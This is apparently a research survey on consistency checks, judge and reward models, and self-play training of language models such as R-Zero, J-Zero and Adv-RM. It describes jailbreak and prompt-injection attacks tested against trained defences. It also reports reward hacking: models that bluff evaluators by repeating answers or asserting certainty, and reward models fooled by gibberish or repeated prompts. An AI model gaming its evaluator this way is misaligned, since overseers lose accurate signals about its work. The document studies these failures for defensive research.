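In forecasting, researchers can compare consistency with accuracy once the events have happened. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by treating a model's forecasts as prices in a betting market. If a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election, a trader can sell two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The inconsistency score is the largest profit a trader could guarantee in a market where prices move as the trader bets.

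For an event and its opposite, with forecasts p and q, the score is:

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The score is zero if p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, and forecasts of 89% and 1% score about 0.06. Both pairs add up to 10 points more or less than 100%, but the score is higher for errors near 0% or 100% because a trader can make more money from them.

Across the models tested, more consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. One especially informative check was whether the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of A and B. On questions from prediction markets, scores on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. But this doesn't show that making a particular model more consistent will make it more accurate, because better models may simply do well on both.

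Paleka and colleagues tested this with a system called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it generates related questions, gets the model's forecasts for all of them, and moves those forecasts to the consistent values that a profit-seeking trader would bet on. For example, if a model gives 50% to a question and 60% to its paraphrase, the adjusted forecast is about 55%. The system adjusts forecasts after the model has made them and doesn't change the model's weights.

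The adjusted forecasts can still be inconsistent. If the model gives 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the adjusted forecasts are about 55% for the original question and about 65% for its paraphrase. The researchers therefore repeated the adjustment up to four times. The table shows results after four rounds with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower numbers are better in every column.

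| Check used to adjust forecasts | Inconsistency on that check, before and after | Average inconsistency on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Both of the above | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
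| Forecasts allow correctly for a second event | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The last check requires the forecast for A to equal the average of the forecasts for A if B happens and if B doesn't, weighted by how likely B is.

Every adjustment reduced inconsistency on the check it targeted, but effects on the other checks and on accuracy were mixed. Making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% roughly doubled the inconsistency on the informative check about A and B, from 0.062 to 0.131, and made the forecasts less accurate. Perhaps the model forecasts negated questions badly and the adjustment mixes those errors into its original answers. Adjustments that used paraphrases or a second event improved the Brier score by 5% to 6%.

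Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. They warned that a model trained to reduce these scores could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten checks, though it fails the one about A and B, because 50% of 50% is 25%. The researchers expected a wide variety of checks to be harder to satisfy without a coherent view of the world, and suggested having an adversary choose checks the model is likely to do badly on. Cost limited their experiments to one or two checks at a time. They estimated that four rounds of adjustment with all ten checks would cost about $2,500 per question.

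*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a more recent method that lowered the Brier score by about 9%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and improved every form of consistency measured. The test questions appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Like ArbitrageForecaster, the method uses forecasts on related questions, but it learns from a training set instead of applying a fixed formula. An alternative that used a language model without this training eliminated the inconsistencies on two measures but made the Brier score about 4% worse, so the gain in accuracy can't come from consistency alone.

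Training a model to forecast can also make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning reduced an 8-billion-parameter forecaster's inconsistency on the checks from Paleka and colleagues by 15% overall. Its inconsistency on paraphrases fell by a third, but it got worse at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

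### Fixing one answer in advance

Developers can decide before training which of two conflicting answers should change. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, using Google's Gemma-4-31B as the judge. Given 57 rules at once, the model often reached an overall verdict on a conversation that conflicted with its judgements on the individual rules. The researchers saved the original model's rule-by-rule judgements and rewarded the model when its overall verdict agreed with them. On new conversations, the rate of inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. As intended, training mostly changed the overall verdicts. The trained model changed 36.4% of them but only 3.7% of its judgements on individual rules.

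Liao and colleagues consider it equally valid to train in the other direction, keeping the overall verdicts and changing the judgements on individual rules. They had no set of correct verdicts, so the result doesn't show that the judge became more accurate.

In security, the choice of target is often clearer. A jailbreak rewords a harmful request so that a model complies with it. A prompt injection hides an instruction in text the model is supposed to process, such as a web page. In both cases, the model should behave as it would without the manipulation. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) trained models to do this using pairs of prompts, one clean and one manipulated.

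Researchers have compared two methods of training a model to treat a manipulated prompt like the clean version. Output training teaches the model to answer the manipulated prompt with the original model's full response to the clean one, including its reasoning. Activation consistency training instead uses the model's internal activations at the few tokens, typically about six, that both prompts share just before the response begins. It records the original model's activations there on the clean prompt, then trains the model to reduce the squared difference between those and its activations on the manipulated prompt, summed over every layer. Neither method looks for logical contradictions between answers.

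The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, to test whether the defences work only on familiar attacks. Against five undefended reasoning models, the attackers succeeded almost every time. Activation training reduced the success of prompt injections more than output training did on four of the five models, though neither really worked on one of them, Gemma-4-E4B. For jailbreaks, activation training brought the attackers' success rate close to zero on three models, while output training was less reliable.

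For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, a developer who relied on a fixed test would have chosen the defence that was weaker against trained attackers. On a standard set of prompt injections, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after activation training. The trained attackers, which had eight attempts at each example, succeeded on 57.4% of examples after output training and 37.0% after activation training.

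Activation training did not make the models more knowledgeable. After the jailbreak training, their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were within a few points of the original models' scores and usually slightly lower. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers that can see a model's internals, or models that use external tools.

These attackers resemble trained questioners, but they were rewarded for making a model misbehave rather than contradict itself. Each attacker also adapted to a model with fixed defences, so the model could not learn from successful attacks.

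## Experiments that train questioner and answerer together

When the questioner and answerer train together, the questioner can find new weaknesses as the answerer overcomes old ones. Researchers have mostly used joint training to teach small language models mathematics without human-written problems. The best-known system, R-Zero, rewards the questioner for problems to which the answerer gives different answers on repeated attempts.

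### The R-Zero loop

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of one language model. The questioner writes maths problems, and the answerer attempts each one 10 times. R-Zero has no code to run as a check, so it relies on how far the answerer's answers agree with each other. In the earlier *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model wrote and solved coding tasks, and running the code showed whether its answers were right.

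If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the questioner's reward is:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

If 5 of the 10 answers agree, p is 0.5 and the reward is 1.0. If 9 agree, the reward is 0.2, and if all 10 agree, it is 0.

Reinforcement learning first trains the questioner to earn more reward while the answerer's weights stay fixed. The researchers then hold the questioner fixed and have it write 8,000 new problems. They keep a problem if between 3 and 7 of the answerer's 10 answers agree, and they treat the most common answer, the majority label, as correct. The answerer then trains on these problems, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other. If it gave the answer 12 six times and 15 four times, training makes 12 more likely even if 15 is correct, so a wrong majority answer tends to remain the most common. These two stages make up one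 round, and the next round starts with the improved answerer.

The filter removes problems that are too easy and some that are too confused to have an answer. Without it, the answerer's average on general reasoning tests was 24.26 instead of 30.41, although its maths average hardly changed. But the filter doesn't really test whether a problem is valid, because a badly worded problem can also split the answers. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) therefore compares answerers trained on the original problems with answerers trained on repaired ones.

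R-Zero comes close to training a questioner that looks for contradictions, since two different answers to one maths problem can't both be right. But Huang and colleagues want problems of useful difficulty, and they cite theoretical work suggesting that a model learns most from problems it gets right about half the time. So if a model gave ten different answers to the same problem, an extreme case of self-contradiction, the questioner's reward would be only 0.2, because p, the share of answers matching the most common one, would be 0.1.

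R-Zero also checks consistency only in the simplest way, by repeating the same question. It never tests whether the answer to one problem is logically consistent with the answer to another. The questioner gets no reward for a problem that the answerer gets wrong in the same way 10 times, so the reward steers it away from consistent errors.

*UniGame* (2025) has a closer aim, but works with images as well as text. It trains a model that both interprets and generates images. The generating side produces difficult cases for the interpreting side, with the goal of making the two more consistent with each other.

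### Higher scores from worse labels

Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero on seven maths benchmarks. Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged 42.58% before training. The table shows its score after each round and the percentage of majority labels that matched answers from Google's Gemini. It also includes a version that used a single set of weights for both roles.

| Round | Maths score, two models | Correct labels, two models | Maths score, one model | Correct labels, one model |
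|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06% | 71.0% | 47.31% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44% | 56.2% | 46.95% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.07% | 48.8% | 45.57% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52% | 42.2% | 43.89% | 33.8% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base followed the same pattern, rising from 49.18% to 53.39% after the first round, 53.84% after the second and 54.69% after the third. Two models derived from Llama gained less, 2.7 and 2.1 points in total.

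Part of the first-round gain did not depend on training the questioner. When an untrained questioner wrote the problems, the 4-billion-parameter answerer reached 44.36% and the larger one reached 51.87%. At those scores, the smaller model had made about a third of its first-round gain and the larger one nearly two-thirds.

A second check compared the labels with GPT-4o's answers to 200 problems from each round and also showed a decline, from 79% to 69% to 63%. The two checks differ by 8 to 14 points, so the decline is better established than the exact levels. The problems also got harder, which explains at least some of the decline. The answerer from round 1 solved 59% of the problems from round 1 but only 47% of those from round 3.

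Surprisingly, the score still rose in round 3, when Gemini agreed with fewer than half of the labels, possibly because a wrong label does limited harm if most of the answers it replaces were wrong too. Huang and colleagues found no single level of label accuracy at which training began to fail. A model with 0.6 billion parameters got worse after round 1, when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved until round 3. They suspect that a model training only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its biases. They also suggest that a model that sets its own problems becomes overconfident, which might explain why the single-model version declined sooner.

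### Why the two sides stall or cycle

Selvendran and Zhang (2026) point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* that an answerer grows confident on the kind of problem its questioner tends to write. Its answers then all agree, whether right or wrong, so the split-answer reward falls to zero and gives the questioner no indication of which problems to try next. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once the answerer can learn nothing more from the generated problems, further rounds behave like self-distillation, in which a model trains to reproduce its own outputs.

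A questioner can also keep earning high rewards without finding anything useful. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that questioners whose reward depends only on the answerer's success rate drift towards artificially complex problems. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, saw this when they reran R-Zero. A measure of variety, based on the number of different word pairs in the problems, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then recovered, mainly because the problems became much longer and longer texts contain more word pairs. The problems also became harder, which the researchers attribute mostly to length rather than to deeper reasoning.

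Cycling happens because each model keeps changing what the other should do. Suppose an answerer gives inconsistent answers about both fractions and angles. The questioner learns to write problems about fractions, and the answerer trains on them until its answers agree. Fractions then stop earning the questioner a reward, so it switches to angles. If the answerer gets worse at fractions in the meantime, problems about them earn a reward again, and the cycle can repeat.

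*DARC* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model of the loop. When an update improves the questioner against the current answerer, the answerer's next update can immediately make that change a step in the wrong direction. Random noise and overly large updates do not cause this. When the researchers reproduced R-Zero and compared answerers and problems from different rounds, accuracy rose and fell instead of changing steadily.

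Alternating the updates, as R-Zero does, keeps one model fixed while the other trains, but what the questioner has learned is still out of date once the answerer has trained. Yu and colleagues alternated 5 steps of questioner training with 10 steps of answerer training, because a single step barely changes what the answerer can do. Their answerer's reward dropped sharply each time it received a new set of problems, then recovered.

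R-Zero also penalises repetition. It groups similarly worded problems within each batch and subtracts the group's share of the batch from each problem's reward. If 30 problems in a batch of 100 are near copies, the reward for each falls by 0.3, for example from 0.6 to 0.3. Removing this penalty lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's maths average from 48.06% to 45.76%.

*R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two gaps in that penalty. The penalty compares problems only within a batch, so a questioner can return to old problems in a later round. It also compares only wording, so it can miss that two differently worded problems require almost the same reasoning. *R-Diverse* keeps a permanent memory of past problems and compares the skills they require, and its gains lasted for more rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that variety stagnates early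 and that standard measures of wording don't detect this. The paper notes that game-playing systems reduce cycling by training against a mix of opponents.

The choice of which problems to train on may matter more than the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that strict control over which problems entered training kept it stable under every reward tested, including one based only on self-agreement, and that no reward was enough without that control. When the answerer's reward depended on self-agreement, giving the questioner access to correct answers made things worse, because the questioner then supplied cleaner problems, on which the answerer settled more quickly into consistent but wrong answers.

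### Finding better problems

Several variants of R-Zero try to improve the problems its questioner writes. One of them, R-Few by Yu and colleagues, adds a small amount of human data. The questioner sees zero to five examples from a small sample of a public dataset before writing each problem. The answerer trains on those examples as well as on the questioner's problems. The variety and length of the problems stayed roughly stable, unlike in R-Zero.

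The table gives average scores on nine maths and general reasoning benchmarks. The full dataset has 232,000 examples, so 1% is about 2,300.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few with 5% of the human data | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| A separate method with all the human data | 54.3% | 56.0% |

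With 5% of the data, the larger model matched a method that used all of it. Examples from one subject mostly helped on that subject, so developers can steer the training of the questioner and answerer by choosing which subjects the examples cover.

Selvendran and Zhang instead measure disagreement among three answerers: a trained Qwen3-4B model, the same model with more randomness in its choice of words, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each solves a problem 10 times, and the questioner earns an extra reward if their most common answers differ. Before weighting, this reward is 0 if all three agree, about 0.58 if one differs from the other two, and 1 if all three differ.

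This reward can favour questions that expose some of the consistent errors R-Zero misses. If both Qwen versions answer 12 every time and Llama answers 15 every time, R-Zero's reward from either Qwen version alone would be zero. With this reward, the questioner gets 0.33 for the split across all 30 answers plus half of 0.58, or about 0.62 in total. But it would get the same reward if Llama, a different and smaller model, were the one making the mistake. The answerer also still trains on majority labels.

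Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems was 45.69% with the new reward, compared with 44.35% after one round of R-Zero. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, accuracy fell from 89.99% to 89.39%. The new version had an additional round of training, which may account for some of the gain. Selvendran and Zhang ran only one round with the new reward, so they could not test whether it prevents the later decline.

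In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave the questioner information about why the answerer fails. In their system, DiagEvo, a separate 4-billion-parameter model compares a solution that agrees with the majority label to one that disagrees. It describes the first difference in their reasoning and stores that description in a memory. In later rounds, the questioner aims some problems at stored mistakes and writes others freely.

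In one case, the answerer had to solve log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Both attempts reached x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one checked that x must be greater than 5, which rules out the negative value. The system recorded a failure to check which values are allowed. A later problem asked for the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. The answerer at first accepted both 3 and −2, giving a sum of 1, but after more training it rejected −2 and answered 3. Its average agreement with itself on such problems rose from 48.2% to 75.0%. Once agreement reaches 70%, the system marks a mistake as mastered and stops targeting it directly, although a model could also reach 70% by repeating the same wrong answer.

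DiagEvo also drops problems whose labels won by a narrow margin. The most common answer needs at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up, so a problem with six votes for the answer 12 and four for 15 would be dropped. With neither the memory nor this rule, 83% of majority labels matched reference answers that people had checked after the first round, but only 65% did after the fifth. On the same fifth-round problems, 72% matched with the memory alone and 75% with both.

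Across nine benchmarks, DiagEvo averaged 53.5% with Qwen3-4B-Base and 57.4% with Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 47.9% and 53.8% for R-Zero. With OctoThinker-8B, it averaged 41.9%, compared with 34.9% for R-Zero. But the 8-billion-parameter model's maths average peaked at 72.3% in round 5 and fell to 71.4% by round 7. Wei and colleagues used 600 questions with known answers to decide which round's model to keep, so they needed some correct answers to know when to stop.

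### Tasks without a single right answer

Majority labels work for maths because each problem has a short answer that a program can compare. Ten good essays on one topic will all differ, so disagreement doesn't show that any of them is wrong. For open-ended tasks, the reward usually comes from a judge model instead.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as both questioner and answerer. A fixed judge model scored the answers. The answerer's reward was its score and the questioner's was the negative of the average score, which made the game zero-sum. This rewarded the questioner for difficult requests rather than for exposing contradictions.

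The researchers measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. With ties counted separately, the original model would win about a third of the time against itself. The zero-sum version won 40.1% of comparisons, close to the 40.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing dataset. But when they applied zero-sum training to the model already trained on that dataset, its win rate fell from 40.9% to 40.0%.

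A zero-sum questioner can gain by making impossible requests. In one case, it requested a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank. In some runs, the exchange became nonsensical, and with one judge model, the answerer learned to reply to most requests in Python code. Kuba and colleagues therefore had the original model rate each exchange for clarity and usefulness, then added the rating to both the questioner's and the answerer's rewards. The game was no longer zero-sum, because both sides gained from a clear, useful exchange. This version won 40.6% of comparisons when training started from the original model and 43.1% when it started from the model that had learned from the dataset.

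A fixed judge model can still hold the answerer back, because its scores stop being useful feedback once the answers are good enough that it can't tell better from worse. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge along with the questioner and answerer. The questioner gets a higher reward when the judge gives the answers low scores, and a penalty for repetition. *J-Zero* comes closest to looking for self-disagreement when it then trains the answerer on the tasks where its repeated answers get the most varied scores.

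If the judge trained on its own preferences, it could reinforce its own biases. Chu and colleagues instead used pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. In half of the pairs, the answerer's reply counts as better than the questioner's reply to the same task, because only the answerer has trained to answer well. In the other half, an answer that the models assembled from smaller subtasks counts as better than one the answerer wrote in a single attempt. Training minimises

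−log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the judge scores the supposedly better answer much higher.

The researchers checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. In the pairs that compared the two models, Claude preferred the answerer's reply 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. It preferred the assembled answers only 21.1% of the time in round 1, but more than half the time from round 4. So only about 55% of the judge's training pairs in the first round matched Claude's preferences.

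The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and 3 with open-ended tasks.

| Training | Checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero with a trained judge | 54.38 | 20.81 |

In the J-Zero researchers' tests, J-Zero improved through all 10 rounds, while R-Zero peaked at round 2. A version of J-Zero with a fixed judge kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, so training the judge seems to delay this plateau. But the fixed-judge version achieved more than 80% of J-Zero's gain on checkable answers and about 60% on open-ended tasks. Much of J-Zero's advantage over R-Zero may therefore come from the judge's initial ability, or from practising on a wider range of tasks. The judge was an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters,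 twice as many as the answerer.

The gains were much smaller with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. J-Zero raised the model's scores from 44.13 to 46.02 on checkable answers and from 16.97 to 17.32 on open-ended tasks, while R-Zero reached 44.91 and 17.05.

The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rose from 92.61% to 93.95% during the main experiment. Most of that gain came from pairs in which the better answer was written more plainly than the worse one. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%.

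## Questioning judge models and reward models

In systems like J-Zero, one model learns from the scores that a judge model gives its answers. If the judge scores confident wording slightly higher, the answering model learns to sound confident even when it is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking. Contradictions between the judge's verdicts can reveal some of its errors before training begins.

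### Three ways to catch a judge contradicting itself

The most common check shows a judge two answers, then shows them again in reverse order. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, it has preferred A to B and B to A, so one of those verdicts must be wrong. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on pairs of summaries of science news articles, without allowing ties. Reversing the order changed the preferred summary for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

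The layout even changed which position a judge favoured. DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned towards the summary next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, it picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. When the article came last, it picked the second in both orders for 26% of pairs and the first for 7%.

Repeating a comparison in the same order would miss a judge's bias towards the first or second position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges released up to early 2026. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, but it picked the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. For the 16 judges that took the full consistency test, reversing the order changed a median of 9% of verdicts on one standard benchmark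 and 17% on a harder one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on the harder benchmark.

A judge can be stable on every pair and still contradict itself across three essays, by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles are rare among triples. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare summaries for coherence and found cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of triples, whereas a judge choosing at random would produce them in 25%. But each document had eight summaries, which form 56 triples, so 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle. Ranking the summaries to contradict as few of the judge's verdicts as possible didn't reliably bring the results closer to human rankings.

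Contradictions are more common if ties count. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) also required that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. OpenAI's GPT-4o broke one of these rules in 24.3% of sets of five answers, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 15.2%. Most violations involved ties, and these may not be errors, because two differences too small for a judge to detect can add up to one it can detect.

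Judges can also score answers one at a time, and researchers can compare those scores with the judge's choices between pairs. If essay A gets 4 out of 5 and essay B gets 3, the judge should prefer A when it sees them together. GPT-4o's scores and choices conflicted on 28.0% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-70B's on 23.3%. Some of these conflicts occur because the scale is coarse. Two answers of different quality can both get a 4, and any preference between them then counts as a conflict.

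Wang and colleagues therefore used a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. On a 5-point scale, for example, a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5 would produce a score of 4.4. Together, these changes cut conflicts to 22.6% for GPT-4o and 14.9% for Llama.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran similar checks on 13 judges using 650 questions. In the easy version, the six answers to each question came from models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from one model. The table shows how often each judge's verdicts failed two of the checks. Here, a change between a preference and a tie also counts as failing the order check.

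| Judge | Order changes verdict, easy | Order changes verdict, hard | Scores conflict with choices, easy | Scores conflict with choices, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 31.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 22.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 38.5% | 59.7% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | – | – |

The human figures include disagreements between people, because different people judged each order. Among the models, Gemini did best on the order check but had more conflicts between scores and choices than GPT-5-Chat, so a judge that passes one check may do badly on another.

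The hard version is closer to reinforcement learning, where a judge usually scores several answers from the same model. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. When they had a judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, the order of the answers changed 16.1% fewer verdicts.

### When a changed verdict matters

Changing the order mostly affects verdicts on answers of similar quality, where a mistake costs little. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking. Each text has a strength, and the probability that text i beats text j is

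1 / (1 + e^−(strength of i − strength of j))

If the strengths differ by 0.1, the stronger text should win about 52% of the time, so a reversed verdict is barely surprising. If they differ by 3, it should win about 95% of the time, so a reversed verdict is good evidence of an error.

They tested six judges on school texts and student essays that people had already rated. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict whichever text came first for only 22% of pairs, and GPT-5.4-nano did so for 78%. But the two judges' rankings correlated almost equally with human ratings, at 0.676 and 0.691. Across all the judges and both sets of texts, consistency on the pairs that people had rated furthest apart correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.897. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.559, which could be chance with only 12 data points.

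Feng and colleagues found a stronger relationship. Judges that were less consistent on the easy questions also made more errors on a separate test with known answers, with a correlation of 0.802. The two results are compatible because the easy questions had answers of clearly different quality.

A questioner rewarded for every changed verdict would learn to find near-ties, pairs of answers of almost equal quality, because those verdicts are the easiest to flip. A better reward would count only contradictory verdicts on pairs that clearly differ in quality, but someone would have to establish that difference. Near-ties also matter more in training than in ranking. Random errors on them tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but if a judge always breaks them in favour of the same style, the model being trained can learn that style.

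None of these studies trained a questioner. They applied fixed checks to answers that already existed.

Judges can also become more consistent by calling more ties. Zarei and colleagues allowed judges to call two summaries equal and had them write an analysis of each summary first. Together, the changes reduced disagreement between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges then called the summaries equal in both orders in 51% to 67% of cases, and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. Many of those ties may be correct, since the summaries were very similar, but a judge that always calls a tie would always pass the order check and give an answerer nothing to learn from.

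### An adversary that looks for disagreement

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, the closest work to a trained questioner for judges. A reward model gives each answer a single score and usually learns from human preferences. Adv-RM trains an adversary to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Unlike a questioner, the adversary responds to existing prompts, and it exposes contradictions between two models rather than within one.

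The adversary starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learns by reinforcement learning. For a prompt x and a response y, its reward is:

- R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)
- R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ is the score from the other reward model, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T(x) is the average R₁ for the original Llama model's answers to the same prompt. C is a constant large enough that the adversary always gets a lower reward when R₁ does not exceed T(x).

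The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ at 10, a response earns 21 if the first model scores it 1 and the second scores it −2, but −9 if both score it 1. If λ were 1, the adversary could earn a reward from good answers that one model merely scored higher than the other did. In a test with stricter criteria for success, giving the two models equal weight cut the adversary's success rate from 93% to 16%. Removing the threshold T(x) cut it to zero.

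The researchers then kept only the responses that beat the threshold and whose disagreement, R₁ − λR₂, was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. To test whether large disagreements indicate bad answers, they used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human values. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the adversary's answers. Disagreement between judges is therefore useful for identifying bad answers mainly when it is extreme.

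People also checked attacks on three leading reward models. In 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, they agreed that the adversary's answer was worse than an ordinary one, even though the reward model scored it higher. An older attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded in only 13% to 20% of cases. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

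To repair a reward model, the researchers paired each adversarial answer with an ordinary answer that scored above average and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the human preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more pairs made later results worse, possibly because the adversary's answers were too similar.

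With the repaired reward models, Llama-3.1-8B kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as it did with a conventional reward model. In the experiment with simulated human values, the best performance reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training took longer to go wrong. This benefit barely showed on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, where the score rose only from 83.29 to 83.99. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as conventional training.

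*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly reports that models trained with more robust reward models stayed closer to their original behaviour, and that a separate judge preferred their answers.

Adv-RM can't find errors that both reward models make. If both give a confident false answer a high score, they don't disagree, so the adversary gets no reward for finding it. The labels can also be wrong, because nobody checks each pair before training. If the first reward model correctly scores an unusual answer high and the second wrongly scores it low, the new reward model learns the second one's mistake.

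### Training a judge to agree with itself

A judge can also learn from its own verdicts. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains judges that write a critique of two answers and then choose one. For each pair, the judge gives eight verdicts, each counted as −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second. The method averages these, adds the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds, and uses the sign of the total as the new label.

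Suppose five verdicts favour the first answer and three favour the second, for an average of −0.25. If earlier labels average 0.5, the two averages add up to 0.25 and the label favours the second answer, against the current majority. Each verdict gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. If the total is zero, the pair gets no reward. A verdict that matches the label can get another 0.1 if its critique is similar in meaning to the others.

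Liang and colleagues tested the judges on five benchmarks with known preferences. The table shows average scores.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with majority labels | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM without the reward for similar critiques | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

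The judges became more accurate as well as more consistent, and did slightly better than judges trained on human labels. For the larger model, half of the gain came from the reward for similar critiques. The judges were also less biased towards one position.

Keeping earlier labels protects against a few unlucky samples, but it can also preserve a mistake. If every earlier label for a pair favours the wrong answer, even eight correct verdicts would only cancel them out, and the pair would earn no reward in that round. The method also cannot detect a bias that affects all of a judge's verdicts equally.

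### Asking whether an answer is correct

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used an evaluator's answers to general questions as a reward. People wrote the questions, such as "Is the answer correct?", in advance. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to "Yes", or a weighted sum of these logarithms when there were several questions or evaluators.

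Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the same model serving as the evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly matching a version trained using the correct answers.

With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's reasoning became formulaic. It repeated its final answer many times or declared that no other conclusion was logical, and the evaluator output "yes". Averaging the rewards from four different evaluators didn't prevent the collapse, because the model learned phrases that most of them rewarded.

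Showing the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the problems was enough to keep accuracy stable. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. One likely reason is that bluffing lowers the model's reward on those problems. If the evaluator can see that an answer is wrong and gives "Yes" a probability of 1%, the reward is about −4.6, compared with nearly 0 for a successful bluff.

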